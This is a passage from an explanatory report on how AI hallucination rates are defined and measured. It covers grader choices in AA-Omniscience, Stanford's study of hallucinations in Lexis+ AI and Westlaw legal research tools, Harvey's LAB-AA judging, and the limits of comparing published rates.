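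The line between partial and incorrect is less clear. The grader's instructions define a partial answer as accurate and nearly complete, but one example marks "1.5" incorrect when the gold answer is version "1.5.0", because it is "correct but incomplete". Another marks "28.1 million" partial when the gold answer is 28, although the instructions elsewhere accept "100.2 million" for 100 million. Only incorrect answers count as hallucinations, so these decisions directly affect the rate. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human grading better than three other models did, but they don't report how often it agreed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead, and its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

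### Stanford's study of legal research tools

Companies that sell AI products have also disagreed with researchers about what to count as a hallucination. After a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters promoted research tools that retrieve legal documents before they answer. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

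Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 preregistered legal questions in the spring of 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. In one of their examples, the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" is accurate if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, incomplete if it cites nothing, and hallucinated if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

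Answers that relied on outdated law also counted as hallucinations. For example, Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, described an abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a real, still valid case that described the old standard. A labeller who checked only whether the linked case supported the answer might well have accepted it.

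The next table gives the published results as shares of all questions, followed by the hallucination rates under the other two denominators. The 19% for Ask Practical Law AI is the share left after subtracting its accurate and incomplete answers; Magesh and colleagues describe it only as more than one in six.

| | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|---|
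| accurate | 65% | 19% | 42% |
| incomplete | 18% | 62% | 25% |
| hallucinated, of all questions | 17% | 19% | 33% |
| hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | 21% | 50% | 44% |
| hallucinated, of answers that were not accurate | 49% | 23% | 57% |

Ask Practical Law AI ranks second, last or first depending on the denominator, because it so often gave no complete answer. Westlaw's high hallucination rate may be partly due to its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

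The labels seem fairly reliable. A fourth labeller, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original label on 41 of 48 answers (kappa 0.77). With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be between about 73% and 93%.

The companies themselves used "hallucination" in other ways. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another meant "responses that sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis's promise concerned its citations, which did link to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could satisfy this promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They also consider a real but misleading citation potentially more dangerous than an invented one, because a lawyer has to read the case to discover the problem.

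Their definition is more useful to a lawyer who wants to rely on an answer. The rates of 17% and 33% contradict the impression that the advertising was likely to give. But they don't measure how often the tools invented cases, so they can't refute the executive's claim of "nearly zero" if it referred only to invented cases.

The published rates are now out of date, more so than the dispute over how to define hallucination. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) repeats them alongside a rate of 43% for GPT-4, and notes that the tools date from May 2024. LLRX's *Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the companies appear to have changed their products since.

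Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a newer legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, uses a different test for hallucination. It gives an agent case documents and asks for work such as memos. One judge lists possible false claims, a second tries to dismiss them, and the task scores zero if any serious false claim remains. The judges look for contradictions of the documents, material wrongly attributed to them, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in them. They don't check citations to case law or statutes, so an agent that relied on *Casey* could pass this check but would have failed Stanford's.

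### Comparing models and predicting errors

Published rates are most useful for comparing models on the same version of the same leaderboard when the gap between them is large. Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 and found a correlation of 0.991, so the broad order is the same on either set. Small gaps are much less informative. FaithJudge flagged 76 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 511 answers and 81 of GPT-4o's, so it ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo higher, but chance or a new judge could easily reverse that difference.

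Published hallucination rates poorly predict how often a particular user will meet an error. AA-Omniscience tests models without web search and tells them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, while many people use models that can search and give them no such instruction. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included questions with false premises and questions about overturned cases. Vectara's articles are private, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble a given office's documents. To find its own rate, a law firm or hospital would have to randomly sample the answers its staff receive, decide in advance how to treat outdated answers, true additions and inferences, and have people check the sample.
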